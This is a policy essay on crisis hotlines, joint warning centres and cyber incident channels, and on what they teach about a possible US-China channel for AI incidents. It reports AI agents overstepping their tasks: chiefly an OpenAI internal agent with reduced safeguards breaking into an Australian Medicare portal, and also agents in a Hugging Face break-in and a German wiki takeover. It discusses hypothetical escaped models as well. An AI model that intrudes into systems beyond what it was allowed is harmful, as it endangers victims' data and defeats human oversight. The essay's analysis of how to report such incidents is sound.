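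Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Disagreements within the American administration were slowing progress on the memorandum, according to a *South China Morning Post* report summarised by the Russian magazine Profil (2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal before the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. A review of recent military contacts in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published the day after the summit, mentions no signing.

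The older consultations have fared better. Officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) calls the discussion candid and constructive but doesn't give the number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules are working.

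### What would show cause and effect

Comparative studies tend to examine rules and cases. *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016) audits the agreements between Russia and Western countries and adds national case studies. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* studies two agreements between Washington and Moscow and judges the 1972 one "largely successful". SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) calls it unclear how effective current measures will be. Such studies can explain how an agreement might work, but they can't separate its effect from that of warmer relations.

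A better study would start with a fixed definition of an incident, such as any approach within a certain distance. As Moss notes, radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure. The researchers would need a record of every encounter, including uneventful ones, preferably from both sides.

Researchers would also need a comparison group that faced the same politics without the same rules. The 1972 agreement provides one, because it left out encounters between submarines. Suppose incidents between surface ships fell from 10 per 100 encounters to 4, while incidents between submarines fell from 10 to 8. Détente would have affected both groups, so it might account for a drop of 2, and the remaining 4 would be a reasonable estimate of the agreement's effect. Submarine records are among the most secret that navies keep, so researchers may have to use another comparison. Other Western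 countries later signed similar agreements with Moscow, and researchers could check whether each navy's encounters became safer after its own agreement or all became safer at the same time.

The United States and China could do this more easily for their new memorandum, since they can start counting encounters before they sign it. The officers in Shanghai discussed topics for their 2027 working group, and a shared count would be a sensible topic to add.

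## Joint warning centres and the value of a shared picture

In a joint warning centre, two rivals look at the same information while an event is still going on, whereas a shared count of naval encounters would show them what happened over the past year. Having the same timely picture is called shared situational awareness. The United States and Russia ran such a centre for a few weeks around New Year 2000, then failed to open a permanent one. A simpler arrangement, in which an office in each capital sends routine messages to the other, has lasted since 1988.

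### What a common screen adds

Officers who see only their own country's data have to interpret every odd reading alone. A Russian satellite once mistook sunlight on clouds for five incoming missiles. American satellites probably wouldn't make the same mistake at the same time, so an officer who could see both sets of data could quickly dismiss the alarm. Speed matters because leaders would have only six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). Officers who have worked a shift together also know whom to ask about later odd readings.

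A country can benefit from giving its rival better warning information. In *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, Steinbruner explains that the United States could reliably tell when no attack was under way, while Russia had inherited a Soviet warning system with gaps in it. Russian mistakes therefore endangered Americans, who would have been safer if Russia had had better information.

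Sharing warning data adds almost nothing if the receiver thinks the sender would tamper with it. Suppose Russian radar shows an American attack, but the screen with the shared American data shows nothing. Officers who know the radar's faults put the chance that the attack is real at 20% before they check the screen. If they think the United States would hide a real attack from it 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 18%. If they think the United States could do so only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. A shared screen is therefore more convincing about a third country's missiles than about the partner's own, which the partner has more reason to hide.

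Steinbruner thinks reassurance would be strongest if both sides shared all their sensor data as it arrived, interpreted it with the same software and were sure that neither could corrupt the system or suddenly cut it off. Each restriction or delay leaves more room for suspicion, and nobody can measure how much is acceptable.

### New Year's Eve in Colorado Springs

Many old computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers worried about what would happen when 1999 became 2000. Experts feared that a faulty warning system might report an attack, though they didn't expect missiles to launch themselves. In September 1999 the American and Russian defence ministers agreed to set up the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability in Colorado (Kozaryn, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*, 1999). Russia had pulled out that spring in protest at NATO's bombing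 of Yugoslavia. It returned after considerable American prodding, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000).

The centre was in an office building at Peterson Air Force Base, near but outside the underground headquarters of the air defence command NORAD. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* described plans for a large video display and a red telephone with a secure line to Russia. By Steinbruner's count, 18 Russian officers worked there with American counterparts from 21 December to 16 January. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators.

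NORAD supplied the warning data, but the two governments had agreed to share only seven facts about any launch: its time, starting point and direction, when and where the missile would land, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. The crews were also supposed to monitor only launches of 500 kilometres or more.

Russia refused to contribute any electronic data, though its officers in Moscow could pass on information by phone. Some analysts thought it didn't want the Americans to learn how far its warning system had decayed. If so, the side with the weaker technology was also worried about leakage, because sharing data could reveal that weakness.

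The officers saw no unexpected launches, and the biggest surprise of the night was President Yeltsin's resignation. They did see Russian forces fire three short-range Scud missiles at Chechnya, a rebellious Russian province, but these fell below the 500-kilometre limit. The limit spared the crews from having to discuss the war in Chechnya, about which their governments disagreed bitterly.

Both sides reportedly found the work pleasant. It showed that officers from rival nuclear forces could share a room and a data feed, but they never had to decide together whether an alarm was real.

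### The centre that never opened

In September 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to permanently share information on missile launches. In June 2000, Clinton and Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement to establish the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. One stated aim of the agreement, reproduced in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe*, was to prevent a missile launch caused by a false warning. The two countries planned to convert a schoolhouse north of Moscow into the center by June 2001, at a cost of $7 million, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

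The centre would have covered both countries' ballistic missiles and space rockets, as well as other countries' missiles that might threaten either side or cause confusion. Each government would have processed its sensor data before sharing it. Russia would have received roughly what the United States had long given its allies, which the American participants considered generous.

The agreement rounded launch times to the minute and directions to the degree. A direction rounded to the nearest degree can be off by up to half a degree, which would shift the estimated landing point of a missile fired from 8,000 kilometres away by about 50 kilometres. The reports would also have left out margins of error, so Russian analysts would have struggled to compare them with their own readings. In a large attack, the analysts would have learned that there were several missiles but not how many.

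These limits protected American sensors from scrutiny. Steinbruner expected the centre to be modestly helpful in normal times, but feared it would fail in a confrontation, when Russia would most need precise data and least trust what it received. Russian experts suggested sharing much more detail about missiles from a smaller area, such as Iran. The Americans preferred to start with rough data about everywhere, because detailed data about Iran would have revealed how well their sensors worked in general.

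Construction was held up by a dispute over whether the United States would pay tax on equipment it brought into Russia and accept liability for the building work, as Russia wanted. In 2001 Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these matters within two months, as Fox News reported.

Jamison was still working on the problem in June 2008, when he joined American lawyers at a meeting in Moscow. A leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes the discussion. When the Russian lawyers asked what damage the Americans had in mind, the examples included a drunken visitor smashing computers and an accident in the car park. The Russian delegation provisionally agreed that the governments wouldn't sue each other, and accepted limited protection for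 American officials. But it wanted American contractors to buy insurance and answer to Russian law, because it couldn't justify their immunity to parliament. The tax terms still needed the finance ministry's approval.

The legal questions were real, but they probably lasted so long because neither government cared enough to settle them. The George W. Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, put missile defence first and distrusted projects inherited from Clinton. By June 2001 the schoolhouse stood abandoned, and local teenagers reportedly went there to drink. The 2008 talks made progress, but Russia went to war with Georgia about six weeks later, and its relations with Washington worsened again.

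### Two offices that kept working

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoided most of these problems because they don't share a building or a live data feed. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each set up an office in its own capital to exchange notifications. The American office opened on 22 March 1988 and sent its first treaty notification on 6 April, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. The first Soviet notification arrived on 2 June. The American office took on a much broader role in 1991, and governments have since also used such centres for cyber incidents.

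Most of the messages are routine. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries told each other when they moved a missile or took a bomber out of service. They exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. Each one made the next easier to check, because inspectors could compare what they found at a base with what the other side had reported.

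Russia stopped sending New START notifications when it suspended the treaty on 28 February 2023. The United States withheld its own from 1 June (State Department, 2025). But the two countries had separate agreements covering missile launches and large exercises. Russia's foreign ministry referred to a 1988 agreement on notice of long-range missile launches (Air & Space Forces Magazine). NTI's *Risky Business* reports that American officials understood Russia would keep sending those notices. The United States was also still giving notice of launches and major exercises, the State Department (2023) said.

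New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States hadn't responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits informally. The 1988 launch agreement doesn't depend on New START, so the duty to give notice of launches remained after the treaty expired. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian commentator, told TASS that continuing the notices was essential.

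In August 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range missiles, submarine-launched missiles or space rockets. The signatories listed in Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026) do not include Russia or China. RT reported that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as unfounded.

When the treaty ran into trouble in 2023, the two sides stopped sending the notifications that helped each check the other's compliance, but they kept sending launch notices. Launch notices also protect the sender, since a country that tests a missile doesn't want its rival to mistake the test for an attack. Both governments therefore had a reason to continue them even while Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

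### What an AI centre could watch

A satellite can detect a missile launch whether or not the country responsible admits it, but a data centre looks much the same from the outside whether its AI models are answering customers' questions or attacking a bank. An AI warning centre would therefore depend mostly on reports from companies and victims, and would have no independent source of data as good as NORAD's.

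Incident data would come closest to a live picture. Each country could report suspected AI intrusions in a fixed format, much like the seven facts in Colorado. A report would state when the activity began, which internet addresses it came from, what kind of network it entered, whether it was continuing and, if known, which model was responsible. Analysts might then notice that the same intruder had entered a Chinese university and an American hospital on the same day, which would suggest a criminal or a runaway model rather than an American attack on China.

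Such a list would reveal little about how a model works, but it would show how good each country is at detecting intrusions. A government that had broken into ten networks could see that its rival had noticed only three. The partners could reduce this leak by reporting only certain kinds of incident, as the Colorado crews did with their 500-kilometre limit. For AI, the limit could depend on the target, such as a hospital or a power grid, rather than on the damage, which may not be clear for weeks.

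Governments could also give notice of dangerous tests, as they do for missile launches. Before a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, a government could share the time and the addresses of the computers involved, without naming the model. If an intruder came from one of those addresses, the victim would know whom to ask. But companies run many hacking tests, so the notices would have to cover only the riskiest ones. An escaped model might also attack from a different address, and a government could schedule a test as cover for a deliberate attack.

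Joint test reports would be slower but could give officials the same figures to argue from. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the similar findings of Chinese and American developers on extreme risks as an opening for the two governments to discuss testing. Either government would find a report signed by both countries' testers harder to dismiss than one from its rival. But new models come out every few months, so the latest report might not cover the model involved in a crisis.

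The International AI Safety Report, a review of published research led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is broader and slower still. Experts nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China, advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The review relies on public evidence, so it carries little risk of leakage. Officials can use it to help them agree on what "loss of control" means, for instance, but not to find out whether a model has just escaped.

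### The case for routine contact

As the September summit ended, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published the call by Kelly and colleagues for Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient communications system to keep conflicts from starting or escalating.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers show how regular use of a channel can help. Staff who handle several messages a day soon notice a broken link or a missing reply. An extra message during a crisis also causes less alarm than a call on a line that has been unused for years. An AI channel could get some of this benefit from routine messages, such as corrections to earlier incident reports or notices that an investigation has closed.

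Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that draws on the US-China maritime talks. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. ChinaTalk similarly suggests a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information and builds up to technical and political cooperation.

Nuclear talks between Washington and Beijing never became regular. The two governments met in November 2023, but China then declined to follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a new dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps for managing those risks.

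Habit also has limits, since Russia ended the daily New START messages after 12 years. An AI channel would probably last longer if each government wanted to send its routine messages for its own protection, even during a quarrel. A government would have this reason to disclose that its own model had escaped if the other side was likely to find the model anyway, but it wouldn't have the same reason to report regularly on how well its companies were complying with an agreement.

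## Cyber channels as models for sharing AI incidents

Governments that want to exchange AI incident reports can draw on the example of computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which handle cyber incidents for a country or organisation and have sent each other reports across borders for decades. Diplomats have built crisis channels on this work. The technical exchange is well established among friendly countries, but there is much less evidence that it helps rivals. The best-documented case involving rivals is a series of messages between the United States and Russia in 2016.

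### What a CERT report contains

A national CERT has a government mandate and serves the country's public institutions and network operators, among others, according to UNIDIR's *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025). Some countries still don't have one. Many national teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), along with teams from companies such as Google and Airbus. FIRST has more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

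Suppose a Dutch team finds that hackers attacked a bank from a computer at a German university. It would send its German counterpart the time of the attack, the computer's internet address and the fingerprints of any malicious files. The German team can use these clues, which responders call indicators, to find the computer without knowing which bank the hackers attacked. A fuller report would also describe what the intruders did, which weakness they used, how serious the damage was and how to repair it.

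The sender usually labels the report under the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely it may be shared. Red restricts the report to its recipients. Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green lets them share it with other security professionals, and clear lets anyone read it. For example, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*, a report on the theft of data about some 12.9 million Australians, is marked clear.

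An incident report can do damage if it reaches the wrong people. A description of an unrepaired weakness gives other attackers much of what they need to exploit it. Naming a victim may embarrass it or attract other criminals. Indicators can also expose the sender's sources. For example, if a report lists an address that was visible only from inside the hackers' own server, they will realise that someone has broken into that server.

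The labels depend on trust, since nothing stops a recipient from ignoring them. Some national teams are also close to intelligence services. Australia's cyber security centre, for instance, is part of its signals intelligence agency. That may suit Australia's allies, but a rival would have to assume that spies will read anything it sends, regardless of the label.

### Three lines between Washington and Moscow

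The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three cyber links that Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on in June 2013. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would regularly exchange indicators of attacks that seemed to come from each other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal questions about incidents of national concern, because they already had staff on duty around the clock. A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council in a crisis.

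This design is sensible because engineers can settle most incidents without diplomats, and diplomats can ask about a serious one without involving a president. A joint working group on cyber threats first met that November. Russia annexed Crimea four months later and the group's meetings stopped, but the communication lines remained in place.

### The message of 31 October 2016

By the autumn of 2016, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was behind the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee. Obama raised the matter with Putin in person in September. On 7 October the US government publicly blamed Russia, and National Security Adviser Susan Rice gave the Russian ambassador a written warning for Putin.

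On 31 October, eight days before the presidential election, the White House sent another message through the risk reduction centres, this one about malicious activity aimed at state election systems. NBC Philadelphia quotes part of it: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." According to VOA's *Kremlin*, a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the Americans used a template designed for crisis communication.

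*The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling* (McClure, 2016) recounts that an American official told the *Post* that the choice of channel "was part of the messaging". Yet the message apparently did not accuse the Russian government of the activity. Rice didn't regard the use of the line as an escalation. Russian officials had often objected that Washington wasn't using the standard channels, and using the line answered that objection.

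The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* counts eight messages in the exchange that followed, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. In one, the Americans supplied further technical details. Moscow denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity, a reply that an innocent government might also have sent.

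The channel didn't stay confidential either. An intelligence official told NBC News that the American message had been "muddled", with no clear line or consequences. emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016), a blog post, called it alarming that someone had leaked criticism of such an exchange. Governments that expect their messages to leak will write them partly for the press.

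### Did the warning work?

American officials thought so at first. In November 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Russia's activity seemed to have "curtailed", according to CyberScoop's *Washington believes they stopped Russian hackers with a press release*. But James Lewis, a security expert at a Washington think tank, thought the hackers had finished most of their work.

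Later evidence supports Lewis. The Senate committee found that hackers from Russian military intelligence had examined the election websites of counties in Georgia, Iowa and Florida as late as October. Days before the vote, possibly after the 31 October message, they sent more than 100 emails carrying malicious software to election officials and organisations in Florida. Stolen emails also kept appearing. The committee concluded that the high-level warnings "may or may not have tempered" Russia's behaviour.

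Avril Haines, then deputy national security adviser, believed that Obama's earlier warning to Putin had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote itself. This is possible, but nobody has shown that Russia had decided to manipulate it. It's also impossible to separate the effect of the October message from those of the earlier warnings and the public accusation.

The use of the US-Russian cyber link in 2016 is a poor test of what an AI channel would mostly do. The White House had presented the link as a way to ask about incidents and prevent misunderstanding, but that year it used the link to warn Russia about activity it already believed was deliberate. The exchange shows that the equipment worked and that a cyber message didn't start a crisis. It is little evidence of how Moscow would have handled a sincere question about an accident.

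### Promises among many countries

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, has the most detailed regional set of cyber measures. It adopted eleven in 2013 and five more in March 2016. Members agree to name contact points, share their views of cyber threats, hold consultations when an incident could cause tension, and encourage people to report software weaknesses responsibly. All sixteen are voluntary. They were in place during the election hacking of 2016, but the United States used its direct line to Moscow instead.

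The United Nations has a simpler measure, a worldwide directory of contacts for cyber incidents. It invited nominations in January 2024, and 92 states, slightly under half of its members, had responded by 9 May, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024).

Contact directories go out of date as officials change jobs. UNIDIR (2023) found that a few of the organisations that run them send "ping" tests, which measure how long each contact takes to answer a trial message. The UN planned its first ping test for 10 June 2024. These tests can identify mailboxes that nobody answers, but the test calls on the US-China military line showed that a contact who answers promptly may still be no help in a crisis.

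Small governments have a different difficulty, which is that the same few officials often have to run every channel. In a United Nations transcript, Vanuatu's representative supports the directory but raises this problem and asks for clear guidance on which channel to use for what. A separate AI directory would add to the burden, and officials might not know which directory to consult, since many AI incidents will look like ordinary hacking at first. Adding an AI specialist to the existing contacts would probably be better.

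The United States and China made their own cyber agreement in September 2015. Each promised not to hack for trade secrets to benefit its companies, and to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity from its territory. They also set up a hotline for problems with these requests, and ministers were to review progress twice a year. The American security company FireEye later counted far fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The regular meetings lapsed after 2017.

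The duty to answer requests is the feature of cyber channels most worth copying, because a channel that carries only voluntary announcements depends on the developer noticing the incident first.

### FIRST suspends its Russian members

Political conflict can interrupt technical cooperation. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian members. Kaspersky (2022), a Russian security company whose industrial response team was suspended, said the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". CovertAction Magazine, a partisan critic of American intelligence agencies, lists the Russian central bank's team and the national team RU-CERT among the other suspended members.

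Kaspersky had an obvious interest in staying, but its argument had merit. Malicious software spreads across the borders of sanctioned countries, and Russian teams see attacks that others miss. But other members had reason to worry about who in Moscow would read what they shared. The suspension didn't forbid members from contacting Russian colleagues directly, though it removed the forum where they would normally have met.

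An AI incident forum with many members could break up in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan. A line between two governments is a little safer, because no third party can vote to expel either of them. The United States and Russia kept exchanging missile launch notices through the same war. But a government can still stop answering, as China has done on its military line.

### Ruhl's hotline

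In June 2024, shortly after American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, Christian Ruhl of the charity Founders Pledge proposed that the two countries apply these precedents to AI. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggests either a dedicated line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines, covering both military and civilian systems.

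The proposal borrows from two Cold War agreements. The 1963 agreement created the hotline, and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement covered what to say on it, including warnings of nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. An AI version could require each country to announce large training runs and the deployment of new military systems that use AI. Ruhl argues that such an agreement would be politically easier than most because it would not address disputes such as chip exports.

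Ruhl gives two examples of how the line might help. In one, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that the craft's behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI model built in a third country is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure.

A hotline fits the first example well because the American armed forces would know what they had lost and roughly where. In the second, neither government would have the developer's records. They could compare what they had seen and agree not to blame each other, but they would soon need to involve the third country.

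The proposal to announce training runs has held up less well. Ruhl compared it to an executive order that required American companies to tell their own government about large runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Such announcements would also show a rival how fast the leading companies were moving. Ruhl recognises the most basic obstacle, that China has ignored hotlines before. He treats this as a reason to work harder on making their use a habit, but doesn't explain how to persuade Beijing to answer.

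*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a narrower channel. It would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about dangers that threaten both countries, such as malfunctions and stolen model weights. Reports of clearly hostile acts by a state would go through other channels. In one option, the US State Department and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would run the American end, and China's foreign ministry and internet regulator would run the Chinese end. Karson and Koh argue that civilian agencies are less likely than armed forces to cut contact during a dispute.

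They define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". That threshold would keep minor events out of the channel. But it would probably also exclude the Australian break-in of June 2026, because nobody was in danger, even though they list unintended effects across borders as a subject for the channel.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government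 gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to a public address for reporting security problems, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff spent the next few days confirming the weakness. Australia's cyber security centre heard about the incident on 15 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the country's AI safety institute didn't all know until nine days after the email.

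The news took 92 days to get from the portal to the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and another nine inside the Australian government. A faster line between capitals could have shortened the last two periods but not the first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a general mailbox, and ordered an urgent review.

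In the meantime, Australia's signals intelligence agency had warned others about OpenAI's agents in advice published on 24 July about the break-in at Hugging Face (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The government did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its own systems five weeks earlier.

Australia is one of America's closest allies, and both countries belong to the institutes' testing network, but the warning arrived as an email from a company to a public inbox. The subject line referred to a "security vulnerability", which suggests a weakness that someone has found but not yet exploited. The body of the email made clear that a model had already exploited it, but a plainer subject line might have reached senior staff sooner.

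OpenAI was also slow to disclose another incident. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of its agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, says that three Australian government systems besides the portal were potentially compromised.

If Services Australia had been a Chinese ministry, OpenAI might have been even less sure whom to tell. Its lawyers might also have worried about sending details of a security weakness to a foreign rival. A named contact on each side and a rule allowing companies to report through their own governments would solve both problems with fairly little effort.

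### What California and New York will hear

A government can share information only about the AI incidents it knows of. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

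If both laws had applied to the Medicare breach and the clock had started on 12 August, New York would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks before Services Australia did, and California by 27 August, two weeks before. But both deadlines run from discovery, so neither would have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

California's law probably wouldn't have covered the breach anyway. It is aimed at grave events, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's law is similar. An agent that enters a foreign government's network without hurting anyone could cause a diplomatic crisis and still fall outside both laws.

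Neither law requires anyone to warn a foreign victim, and U.S. states don't conduct foreign policy. But California's law allows officials to forward reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. CAISI could receive those reports, remove what a rival shouldn't see and pass the rest to the State Department. That route would work best if both states agreed to forward any report of an incident with a foreign victim the day they received it.

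A patchwork of state rules would probably also produce uneven data, according to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which calls for a common national framework. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a voluntary federal hub that would also take reports from whistleblowers and people who have suffered harm. The hub would be too broad to connect directly to a crisis channel, because it would also collect cases of discrimination. But someone outside an AI company might report an incident that the company had missed or hidden.

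Karson and Koh consider domestic reporting underdeveloped in both China and the United States, but don't think the two governments should wait for it to improve before setting up a channel. That seems right, provided each government tells the other how limited its domestic reporting is. Otherwise, if Washington said nothing because it hadn't heard about an incident, Beijing might conclude that none had happened.

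### A minimal notice

Karson and Koh suggest basing a common form on existing ones, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. The form below is shorter, on the assumption that a duty officer has to fill it in within an hour. The examples come from the Medicare case.

| Field | Example | Would the sender withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | An AI agent broke into a government system | No, because the receiver needs it to judge the urgency |
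| Time, and whether it is continuing | 19 June, early morning; apparently over | Rarely, though an old date shows how slowly the sender noticed |
| System entered | Medicare statistics portal | From everyone except the victim and its government, to protect the victim |
| What the agent did there | Read program files and settings; created a small test file | No, because the victim may be able to check it |
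| Weakness used | A way to run commands through the public reporting page | From everyone except the system's operator, until someone repairs it |
| Internet addresses the agent used | The addresses of the computers it ran on | Sometimes, if other customers or secret projects use the same ones |
| Developer and model | OpenAI; an internal agent with fewer safeguards | The developer's name, rarely; the exact model, often, because it may reveal an unreleased product |
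| Task and instructions | Research into medical spending | The purpose, no; the full instructions and logs, yes, because they show how to get the most from the model |
| How the sender found out | A review of past agent runs | Often, because it shows what the sender's monitoring or spying can detect |
| What remains unknown, and the next update | Whether the agent entered other systems; update in 24 hours | No, because an honest gap now prevents an apparent lie later |

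The sender can share most of what the victim needs in the first hour without revealing much sensitive information. The more sensitive fields mostly concern the model and the sender's methods, and they matter more for finding out later why the incident happened. Godek and Elmgren want a separate consultation after each incident, which would be a better place to negotiate over sharing those fields.

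The description of the weakness is the exception, because it is both urgent and dangerous. The sender could put it in a separate encrypted message that only the system's operator can open. Duty officers in both capitals would then know that a repair was needed without learning how to break in. This wouldn't suit every case. A Chinese ministry might give the security services access to its operator's mailbox. The same weakness might also exist in American systems, and an American sender would want to repair those first, which could take days.

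The sender should also write "withheld" in any field it chooses not to fill in and "unknown" in any field it can't. Otherwise the receiver couldn't tell whether the sender was keeping the information secret or didn't have it.

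## How treating AI as a security matter affects cooperation

If a government treats AI as a matter of national security, its officials will probably write "withheld" more often on incident notices, and they may need an intelligence agency's permission to send a notice at all. But that government may also pay for the experts who can spot incidents.

### A speaker, a threat and an audience

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in a 1998 book. In this theory, a speaker, usually a political leader, describes an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the relevant audience agrees, the speaker can take exceptional measures that people would normally reject. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes a description of securitization as taking politics "beyond the established rules of the game".

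The speech is itself an act. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* cites the book's comparison with making a promise or naming a ship. But as Léonard and Kaunert explain, the speech is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it. Suppose a president calls Chinese AI models a threat to the nation's survival and asks Congress for emergency powers to ban them. Whether the president has securitized the models depends on whether Congress agrees, not on whether the models are really dangerous. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, stresses a shared understanding within a political community.

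Much of the security talk about AI falls short of this standard. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a contest that "will shape the global balance of power for decades", which is a grave claim but not one about survival. The American audience is also divided. When officials threatened action against Chinese AI companies in July 2026, nearly 200 American startups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce.

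Other scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, argue that securitization can also happen through routine administrative work. On this view, whom a testing institute reports to and who gets its results can make AI a security matter, even if no minister ever calls it a threat to survival.

Cooperation could suffer in several ways. Officials might classify test results that they would once have published, and security agencies might take over the institutes that run the tests. Governments might exclude rivals from meetings, or publish results mainly to win customers and justify sanctions. Outsiders could see each of these changes at least partly, so they can check whether any accompanied the renaming of the British and American institutes in 2025.

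### Britain's institute becomes a security institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute's founding plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), already covered both safety and security. It listed four subjects for evaluation: abilities that criminals or weapon-makers could use, harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of control.

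Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department would handle. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. But he kept loss of control on the agenda and told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", LBC reported. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the government's announcement that the focus had been on security "from the start", according to Fortune (2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying he was "deeply concerned". Most of the subjects in the founding plan survived, which partly supports Hogarth's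 claim. Even some social research continued. In December 2025 the institute reported that a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support, according to sources listed in the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*.

Dropping bias as a research subject may still make cooperation harder, which neither side mentioned. Bias is one of the least sensitive subjects for a joint test, so it would have been one of the easiest for Britain to study with China.

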